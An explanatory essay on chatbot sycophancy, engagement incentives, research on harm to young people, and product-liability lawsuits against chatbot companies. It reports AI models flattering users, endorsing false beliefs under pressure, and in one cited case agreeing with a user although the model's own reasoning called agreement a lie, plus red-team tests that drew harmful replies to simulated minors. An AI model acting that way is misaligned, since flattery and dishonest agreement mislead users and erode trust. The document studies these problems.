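Developers also train chatbots on people's reactions, but in a different way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. After initial training on large amounts of text, the company fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, "reward signals" are used to score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can measure correctness, safety or whether users like the answer, and the developer has to choose how much each one counts.

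A case from a study of sycophancy, recounted by The Decoder, shows how a chatbot can flatter a user instead of correcting them. Someone asked whether they had been wrong to hang their trash on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, answered that the person's "intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

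In an example with invented numbers, a developer trains a model on those two replies. Of 100 users who see the flattering reply, 70 give it a thumbs-up and 30 a thumbs-down. The correct reply gets 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, because people dislike hearing that they were wrong. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the average approval is 0.4 for the flattering reply and −0.2 for the correct one. On a separate accuracy signal, the correct reply scores 1 and the flattering one 0.

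| Reply | Accuracy | User approval | Total if accuracy counts for 50% | Total if accuracy counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Training favours the correction when the weights are equal, but favours flattery once accuracy counts for less than 37.5% of the total. The effect would extend beyond questions about parks to those about medicine and marriage, because the adjustment changes the model that answers all of them.

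Other features shape the user's relationship with the chatbot over time. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that a character in a companion app usually starts as a hidden block of text that gives its background, traits and sample dialogue. A memory feature stores facts from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads before it replies, so a chatbot may ask how yesterday's exam went. Many chatbots also end a reply with a question or an offer of further help, and an app can send a notification in a character's name.

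Namvarpour and colleagues studied how such features affect attachment, using 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. They concluded that a chatbot feels like a partner who gives something back because it responds to what the user has just said, draws on their past conversations, and seems to be a particular individual. Users who knew the partner was artificial could still feel guilt, obligation or grief. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the study can show how dependence develops but not how common it is.

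Product testing can also make a chatbot more engaging, even if the company never trains the model to prolong conversations, because the company may keep whichever version people use more. Before a general release, OpenAI gives a new model to a small group of users and compares it with the existing one. In these A/B tests, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and "usage patterns".

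### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented failure of this kind happened in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, and the new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had noticed the problem and changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

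OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The last two columns of the table show this shift. OpenAI added that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

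OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Most automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the new model. A few of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' reaction and later called that decision "the wrong call".

This is OpenAI's own account, and nobody outside the company can check how much each change contributed. It is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery and that flattering models can do well in ordinary product tests, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to increase the time people spent with ChatGPT.

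### Measurements from 2026

Sycophancy continued after the rollback, and other developers' models had the problem as well as OpenAI's. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from several developers and found that, on average, they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

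In experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers as better, put more trust in the models that gave them, and were more inclined to use those models again, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair a quarrel. A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change the effect on people's judgment, so agreement seems to matter more than personality in a single exchange. A friendly persona may still matter over months of use, which the experiments did not cover.

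Researchers usually test models through the developers' API, while the public uses an app or website. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two using 57,000 responses to the same kind of Reddit dilemmas. They counted how often models validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's framing, or told both sides of the same quarrel that they were right.

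| Product | Sycophantic responses, consumer website | Sycophantic responses, developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four products were more sycophantic on the website, possibly because companies instruct their consumer versions to be warm and supportive. But Klem and Peters could not identify the cause, and DeepSeek was less sycophantic there. The totals also include gentle wording that may be appropriate for someone in distress, so they do not measure how often the products gave harmful advice.

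Chatbots are more likely to endorse a user's false belief in a long conversation. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models by having another language model play a stubborn user who held a false belief and argued for up to 25 turns. The models had endorsed the falsehood in 25% to 51% of cases within five turns, and in 65% to 97% by the end. In a few of these cases, the model never had the right answer. Emotional appeals weakened the models' answers more than other tactics did. Few real users are so persistent about a factual error, but a person with a delusion or a grievance might be.

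### Does the analogy hold?

The argument that carries the case against social media over to chatbots has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Platforms optimized feeds for engagement.
2. This harmed users.
3. Companies optimize chatbots in the same way.
4. Chatbots will therefore harm users in the same way.

Platforms almost certainly optimized their feeds for engagement. Haugen described this to Congress, and the European Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok describe a design that constantly "rewards" users with new content. Whether this harmed users is more disputed. The claim of harm covers both the hours spent scrolling and the content users saw, and evidence that one was harmful is only weak evidence about the other.

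Companies optimize chatbots only partly in the way they optimize social media feeds. A thumbs-up rates one answer, whereas watch time measures how long a person stayed. A feed also adapts to each viewer within minutes, while a given chatbot uses the same trained model for everyone and is personalized only through memory and the current conversation. The companies' incentives are more alike than their methods. Cheng and colleagues found that people intend to return to models that flatter them. If they do return, a company that measures repeat use has a reason to tolerate flattery.

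A company's incentive to keep people using its product depends partly on how it earns money. A platform that sells advertising gains from every extra minute users spend on it, and free chatbots that carry advertising have much the same incentive. A chatbot subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses, so in the short run it would do better if subscribers wrote less. But it also needs them to renew, and attachment to the chatbot gives them a good reason to. Namvarpour and colleagues warn that subscriptions and limits on memory can turn emotional attachment into economic dependence, since a user may have to keep paying to keep the relationship as it was.

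Sycophancy also appears where nobody profits from attention. Tang and colleagues tested Olmo, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. When a simulated user pressed a stereotype, the version of Olmo trained to follow instructions always rejected it at first, but gave in within 25 turns in 44% of cases. Klem and Peters similarly found that models reached through developer access were highly sycophantic without the consumer website around them. Campaigners have a weak case when they treat flattery itself as proof of a plan to addict children, but a stronger one when a company knows about the flattery and leaves it in place because users come back.

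Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because chatbots and social media can do different kinds of harm. A private chat has no audience, so it exposes a teenager to less bullying and comparison with classmates, and no stranger can make contact through it, although other users write many of the characters on Character.AI. But because a chatbot replies, it can agree with a delusion or encourage a plan for suicide in a single evening, without any compulsive use. The same ability lets a developer train it to recognize distress and direct the user to help, which a feed of other people's videos can do only clumsily.

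The remedies also differ, because a platform can remove infinite scroll without changing any posts, but making a chatbot less sycophantic means changing what it says. Limits on a chatbot's notifications or memory are much closer to the remedies for social media.

### A small alignment problem

AI researchers describe the same flattery as an alignment problem. Developers want a model that gives helpful answers, but they cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they train on a proxy such as users' ratings. If a rating roughly combines how much an answer helps with how much it pleases the user by agreeing, training for high ratings will find some answers that help a lot and others that merely please. Any gap between ratings and helpfulness matters more as the developer optimizes ratings more strongly. A measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, a pattern economists call Goodhart's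 law, after Charles Goodhart. Watch time is also a proxy for what viewers value.

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in Science responding to Cheng and colleagues, found "a tension at the heart of AI alignment" in their results. The GPT-4o episode shows why this tension is hard to resolve by testing. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval, then relied on users' approval again to judge whether the training had worked, so the test had the same bias as the training.

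Giving models more knowledge would not necessarily stop them from giving in to users. Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In the turns they analysed where the model had given in, the reasoning still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated user wrongly insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed without it. Alignment researchers find this more worrying than ignorance, because training had made the model likely to give the wrong answer even though it had the right one.

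Sycophancy is a small case because people can recognize flattery when they look for it, and OpenAI could withdraw the faulty model within days and train against the problem. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the system card for GPT-5, the model's published safety report, describes a reward signal aimed at sycophancy. An earlier audit, cited by Klem and Peters, found that the average intensity of open flattery in ChatGPT fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5, on a scale up to 3. But GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model and the most resistant of the four that Tang and colleagues tested, still endorsed the user's false belief in 65% of the long conversations. A reward signal against flattery is another proxy, and it covers only the kinds of flattery its designers thought to measure.

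## What is known about harm to young people

Knowing how companies train their chatbots is not enough to show whether the products harm children, because a chatbot can flatter a teenager every evening without doing lasting damage. People debating this often combine four claims that each need their own evidence.

- Many minors use chatbots. A survey of a representative sample can show this, as long as its questions separate homework from companionship.
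- Some minors come to harm while they are using chatbots. Reliable records of a few cases are enough, such as chat logs and medical notes.
- The chatbot caused the harm. To show this, researchers need to know what would have happened without the chatbot. The best method is to decide at random who uses the product. Failing that, they can follow the same people over time and try to rule out other explanations.
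- The harm is common enough to change population figures, such as the rate of teenage depression. This depends on the size of the effect and on how many people it reaches.

A lawsuit like Megan Garcia's depends on what caused one boy's death, so the court can largely ignore national statistics. A legislature that wants to bar all minors from companion chatbots needs to know more, including how often the products cause harm and what children would lose without them.

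### The dispute over social media

Depression and self-harm among American teenagers, especially girls, rose sharply after about 2012, as smartphones became common. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, drew attention to the timing in 2017. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media were the main cause, because they took time from sleep and friends. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in a review for *Nature* that most of the evidence was correlational and could reflect teenagers who were already depressed spending more time online.

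The two camps also disagree about the size of the correlation. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues used surveys of this kind to look only at social media use among girls, and found a correlation of roughly 0.2.

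The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, and a correlation of 0.2 explains 4%. If girls were split into equal halves by social media use and again by level of depression, a correlation of 0.06 would put about 53% of heavy users and 47% of light users in the more depressed half. A correlation of 0.2 would put 60% of heavy users and 40% of light users there. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side averaged, since Orben and Przybylski combined boys with girls and social media with television. A gap of 20 percentage points would matter a great deal if social media caused it, but the correlation cannot show that.

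Experiments find small effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and reported in 2020 that well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, six weeks off Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. When the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024, he could not distinguish the average effect from zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed studies lasting a day with studies lasting weeks.

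Haidt's better objection is that these experiments remove one person from a network while that person's friends stay on it. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may miss party invitations. Luca Braghieri and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which gained access at different dates from 2004, each as a whole campus. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The students were mostly adults, though, and Facebook then had no algorithmic video feed.

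More recent research focuses less on hours of use. *Associations of smartphone use duration and loneliness with depressive symptoms*, a study of Korean adolescents, reports that longitudinal research generally finds small effects of screen time and stronger links for compulsive use.

Age bans could test Haidt's argument more directly because they apply to whole groups of friends. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms since December 10, 2025, and its government said the following month that companies had removed about 4.7 million accounts. That figure is an imperfect measure of compliance, since a child may have had several accounts or opened a new one. Effects on mental health are harder to measure because the ban covered the whole country at once, leaving no similar group of Australian children for comparison.

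### How many young people use chatbots, and for what

Most American teenagers use chatbots, but mainly for ordinary tasks. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, conducted in the autumn of 2025. Of those surveyed, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

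Many children start using chatbots before they turn 13, the minimum age for the most popular ones. According to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one. Nearly half of teenagers used one at least weekly. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other kind of screen media in the survey. Just 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without. These answers fit a homework tool better than an addictive companion, although people can use something compulsively without enjoying it.

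Estimates of how many young people use AI for emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. A survey by researchers at the RAND research institute, described in PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*, found that one in eight people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, which is close to Pew's figure. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide prevention charity, reported that nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. It surveyed more than 5,500 students at schools enrolled in its own programmes, so they may not be typical. Its question also covered much milder uses. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), for example, a stressed 15-year-old in Texas describes repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades, which few people would call a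 substitute for therapy.

The most quoted figure comes from a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, which found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion (cited in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025). That total includes teenagers who tried one only once, so it does not measure how many depend on them, which is a much smaller number.

### What testers and incident reports have found

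Campaign groups have tested chatbots by posing as children. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate set up ChatGPT accounts for fictional 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent 60 such prompts to the model repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. Also in 2025, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI chatbots from child accounts and logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes.

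*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites research that simulated teenage crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. Companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of these crises and referred the supposed teenager to relevant help in only 10%.

Such tests are strong evidence that a safeguard has failed, and anyone can repeat them after the company says it has fixed the problem. Because testers deliberately try to get harmful replies, the tests don't show how often real teenagers receive them, or whether the replies injure anyone. Saha and colleagues found a related weakness in research on safeguards. Most of the safeguards in the 100 studies they reviewed were only proposals, and researchers who evaluated one often measured its technical performance instead of whether it protected anyone.

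*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 public reports of AI harming a minor or plausibly putting one at risk. The paper defines AI broadly enough to include a school's weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed a student.

The most common specific harm was sexualization, with 316 incidents. In one, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make nude images from ordinary photographs of their classmates. Another 131 incidents involved sexual exploitation. The researchers recorded 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. They identified overreliance or misleadingly human-like design as the main failure in 146 incidents, or 11%.

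These are counts of news reports, lawsuits and official actions, so they don't measure rates of harm. Newspapers are more likely to report a fake nude that spreads around a school than a young person's slow withdrawal from friends, so the collection almost certainly understates dependence. The two people who classified each incident agreed only moderately about what had gone wrong. Still, the collection shows that the debate about companions can be narrow. No safeguard for the person chatting would have protected the girls in Almendralejo, who had never used the app.

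The best descriptions of dependence come from young people's own accounts. Namvarpour and colleagues found Reddit users describing lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and distress when a service went down. Others wrote about comfort or rehearsing a difficult conversation before having it with a real person. The researchers used a language model to guess which users were teenagers from clues such as mentions of teachers and exams, so some were probably adults.

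Parents and experts in developmental psychology also disagree about when a conversation becomes harmful. Yu and colleagues showed both groups excerpts from young people's Character.AI chats. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm. A study that counts alarming messages will therefore find more harm than one that looks for lasting dependence, even in the same logs.

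### Does the chatbot cause the harm?

Young people who turn to chatbots for emotional support have worse mental health on average than those who do not. The Jed Foundation found that they were lonelier and more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use worsened students' mental health or whether students who were already distressed turned to AI.

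A similar link appears among adults. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. If 10% of other adults had depression that severe, about 12.6% of daily users would.

Studies that follow the same people over time can help establish whether poor mental health or dependence on AI came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, calls such evidence "especially limited" but describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. This result fits the idea that troubled teenagers become dependent on AI better than it fits the claim that chatbots make teenagers depressed. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of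 Generative AI* adds that the pattern held mainly for those who used AI to escape or to socialize.

A newer study gives campaigners somewhat more support. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged with the chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and those who were heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The effects were tiny. Users whose initial engagement was one standard deviation above average had well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower through their later engagement. Initial engagement had no significant direct link with later well-being.

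The order of events is also not fully clear, even though the surveys were a year apart, because Zhang and colleagues measured later engagement, time with other people and later well-being in the same second survey. Their results would look much the same if people had first lost touch with friends and then turned to Character.AI. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes more generally that a statistical model cannot establish the order of things measured at the same time. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, and the study covered Character.AI users in general, not minors.

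*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* shows how hard such results can be to interpret. The study surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots later had more social anxiety, which in turn predicted loneliness. But the same analysis linked greater support directly to less loneliness.

The most cited experiment is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The participants were adults, not minors. Their average age was 39.9, and about half had full-time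 jobs.

Loneliness and time spent socializing both fell slightly, on average, over the four-week trial. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent, a finding that newspapers and campaigners have emphasized. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more.

The random assignment can show only the effects of voice and topic. People who discussed personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent on the chatbot. At typical levels of use, people who used either voice were a little less lonely than people who typed. This suggests that a more human-like product is not always more harmful, at least for adults who use it about five minutes a day. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of design for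 young users, warns that the results do not automatically apply to adolescents.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports a much smaller experiment, with 52 participants. People felt no more dependent on an AI after friendly chats with it than they did after keeping a journal, and the two activities did not differ in their effect on loneliness. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a small effect, or a serious effect on one person in a hundred.

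### Evidence of benefit

The evidence of benefit is strongest for chatbots built as treatment. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, reports randomized trials in which structured therapy programmes reduced symptoms in the short term. There is less evidence that open-ended companions help. According to the review, dependence has been documented in some groups of users, but nobody has yet measured it as a causal effect across a population.

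Even apps built for mental health do not always help with illness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomized trial of an app designed to build psychological strengths. The app improved well-being but showed no benefit for depression, anxiety or stress, possibly because few participants had serious symptoms at the start.

The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* describes a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. It found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had used tools not designed for that purpose. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know they could get professional help, were two to three times more likely to have used AI this way. For many of them, the realistic alternative to ChatGPT was probably no help at all. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health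 in the AI Era* adds that short-term relief was common but often did not last, and that experiences were worse when AI replaced care.

Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika and reported in 2024 that 3% of them, about 30 people, said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Nobody can verify those accounts, and the students had chosen to keep using the product. But a prevented suicide leaves no lawsuit or news report, so public records will always include more of the harm chatbots do than of the help they give.

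### Individual deaths and the base rate

If a boy kills himself and his chat log shows that a chatbot encouraged him to do it, the log proves that the product can encourage suicide and that its safeguards failed. It also shows roughly how the conversation reached that point. An investigator can judge how much the chatbot contributed by comparing the log with the boy's messages to friends and his medical history. The log cannot show how often this happens, or with certainty that he would have lived without the chatbot.

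Some teenage chatbot users will die by suicide even if chatbots are harmless, because so many teenagers use them. In a hypothetical country, 1,200 of the 20 million people aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year, which are round numbers of about the right order for the United States. If 64% of them use chatbots, as Pew found, and users and non-users would face the same risk without chatbots, then 768 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots caused none of the deaths.

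| Assumed effect of chatbots on users' risk | Deaths among users | All deaths aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower it by 5% | 730 | 1,162 |
| None | 768 | 1,200 |
| Raise it by 5% | 806 | 1,238 |
| Raise it by 20% | 922 | 1,354 |

If chatbots raised users' risk of suicide by 5%, they would cause 38 deaths a year, a terrible harm that would be hard to detect in the national figures. Chance alone makes an annual count of 1,200 vary by about 35 (the square root of 1,200), and users' risk would have to rise by about 9% to move the total by twice that amount. A flat suicide rate is therefore not evidence that chatbots are harmless. A series of lawsuits doesn't show that the rate has risen, either.

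Teenagers who seek emotional support from chatbots probably differ from those who don't. If the 12% who do had twice the average risk before they started, 288 of them would die each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many would leave chat logs full of despair. A reporter who read those logs could easily conclude that the chatbots were responsible, when the teenagers had turned to chatbots because they were already distressed.

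OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The figure includes adults as well as minors and relies on OpenAI's own detection methods. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about one in five high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service that teenagers use heavily will receive such messages. OpenAI's estimate is good evidence that ChatGPT's responses matter to a great many people, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made them suicidal.

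### Compared with the evidence on social media

The evidence that chatbots harm young people in general is weaker than the evidence about social media was when states began to regulate it. By 2022, when California adopted its design code, researchers had large surveys covering many years, an experiment in which people gave up Facebook, and a study of its spread to colleges. Even with this evidence, a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health at the population level.

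When California enacted its first law on companion chatbots in October 2025, the best-known trial was Fang and colleagues' study of adults, and Pew had not yet published its figures on emotional support. Research since then has improved estimates of use far more than estimates of harm.

In individual cases, the evidence of harm is often stronger for chatbots than for social media, because there is usually a transcript of the conversation. Lawyers in a social media case may have to reconstruct which of thousands of videos a girl saw and how they affected her.

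Some laws need stronger evidence of harm than others. A duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line imposes little burden and could save lives even if chatbots cause no suicides. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) supports such precautions, although it opposes most of the chatbot rules that legislators have borrowed from social media. A ban for all minors needs much better evidence, because it would also take chatbots away from teenagers who have nobody else to talk to.

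## The chatbot as a defective product in court

Parents who sue a chatbot company over their child's death have to fit their case into product liability law, which judges developed for physical goods such as cars, ladders and power tools. Their lawyers argue that the chatbot is a product and that the company's design choices caused the injury, such as letting a character insist that it is a real person or giving a 14-year-old the same access as an adult. If a court agrees, Section 230 doesn't protect the company, because the parents are not treating it as the publisher of someone else's content. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle, because the parents object to how the product works rather than to the ideas it conveys.

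Companies dispute each of these steps, starting with whether a chatbot counts as a "product". In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants, because the judges refused to treat the contents of a book as a product. But they distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it answers a question about mushrooms, but its age check and its memory are more like parts of a machine.

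### What a family has to prove

A design defect is a design flaw that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, and American courts have two main tests for it. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or foreseeable way. Parents have a good argument under this test, since ordinary consumers don't expect a homework helper to encourage a suicide. But in 1994 California's Supreme Court limited the test to designs that people can judge from everyday experience, and chatbot companies will probably argue that few jurors know what to expect of a language model.

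Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the dangers of a design against its benefits. They consider how likely and how serious the injury is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. In many states the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design. In California, since 1978, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has had to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

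In an example with invented numbers, a companion chatbot has 2 million teenage users, and each year 50 of them seriously injure themselves after it encourages them to. The family's expert proposes a version that stops any role-play when a user mentions suicide and gives the number of a crisis line. This version would prevent 20 of the injuries, but it would interrupt 400,000 harmless conversations, and 4 other teenagers would injure themselves after the chatbot stopped the role-play. The company's expert instead discusses a ban on minors. Both experts value an injury at $5 million, an interruption at $20 and a year's use of the app at $150.

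| Yearly effect (invented figures) | Stop role-play and refer | Bar all minors |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented | 20, worth $100 million | 50, worth $250 million |
| New injuries | 4, costing $20 million | 5, costing $25 million |
| Running cost | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lost usefulness | $8 million | $300 million |
| Net benefit | $62 million | −$95 million |

On these figures the existing design is defective, because a better one was available. It doesn't matter that a ban would cost more than it saved, since the family needs only one reasonable alternative. But if the referral prevented 7 injuries instead of 20, it would be worth $35 million against costs of $38 million, and the company would win. Juries rarely do such arithmetic openly, and researchers can't yet supply the most important figure, the number of injuries the change would prevent. The family must also show that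 the safer design would have helped their own child.

A plaintiff claiming failure to warn has to show that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger that users would not recognize, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have made a difference. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes a radio host's defamation suit that failed partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT's output was sometimes wrong. A warning about factual errors would help a company much less against a claim that its product encourages dependence.

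Negligence concerns the company's conduct more than the product itself. The plaintiff must show that the company had a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and that its breach of that duty caused an injury. Some plaintiffs add negligence per se, which treats the violation of a safety statute as proof of carelessness. Four of the families suing OpenAI rely on California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. They may have trouble proving that the company acted deliberately, because its employees never saw the conversations.

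A wrongful death claim lets relatives recover for their own losses, such as financial support and companionship. It requires proof of an underlying wrong, usually negligence or a product defect. Families normally add a survival claim, which lets the estate recover what the dead person could have sued for.

### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

Social media companies faced juries before chatbot companies did. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers and had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the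 trial.

In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals appear to be pending.

The verdict is a weaker precedent for product liability than its reputation suggests. The judge had dismissed the strict liability claims in 2023 and let only negligence claims of this kind go forward, so the jury never decided whether Instagram is a defective product. She also told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts K.G.M. saw. No other court has to follow a jury's verdict. But the outcome is somewhat encouraging for chatbot plaintiffs, because the jurors blamed a platform's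 design for one person's mental illness even though researchers still dispute the effect on teenagers in general.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, instead sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law for misleading the public about children's safety. In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, describes it as the first jury verdict in the country against Meta over child safety.

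Other states' claims against Meta went to trial in Oakland that August. Less than ten days later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety measures (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement does not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts (Electronic Privacy Information Center, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

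### What the Garcia ruling decided

Megan Garcia's October 2024 complaint was the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot company. Character.AI, its founders and Google all asked the court to dismiss it. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused most of their requests in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Conway decided only whether the law could give Garcia a remedy if a chatbot had caused the death of her son, Sewell Setzer.

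| Question | Judge Conway's answer |
|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it |
| Is the chatbot's output protected speech? | Undecided |
| Can the company invoke its users' right to receive speech? | Yes |
| Did the company owe a duty of care? | Yes, on the facts alleged |
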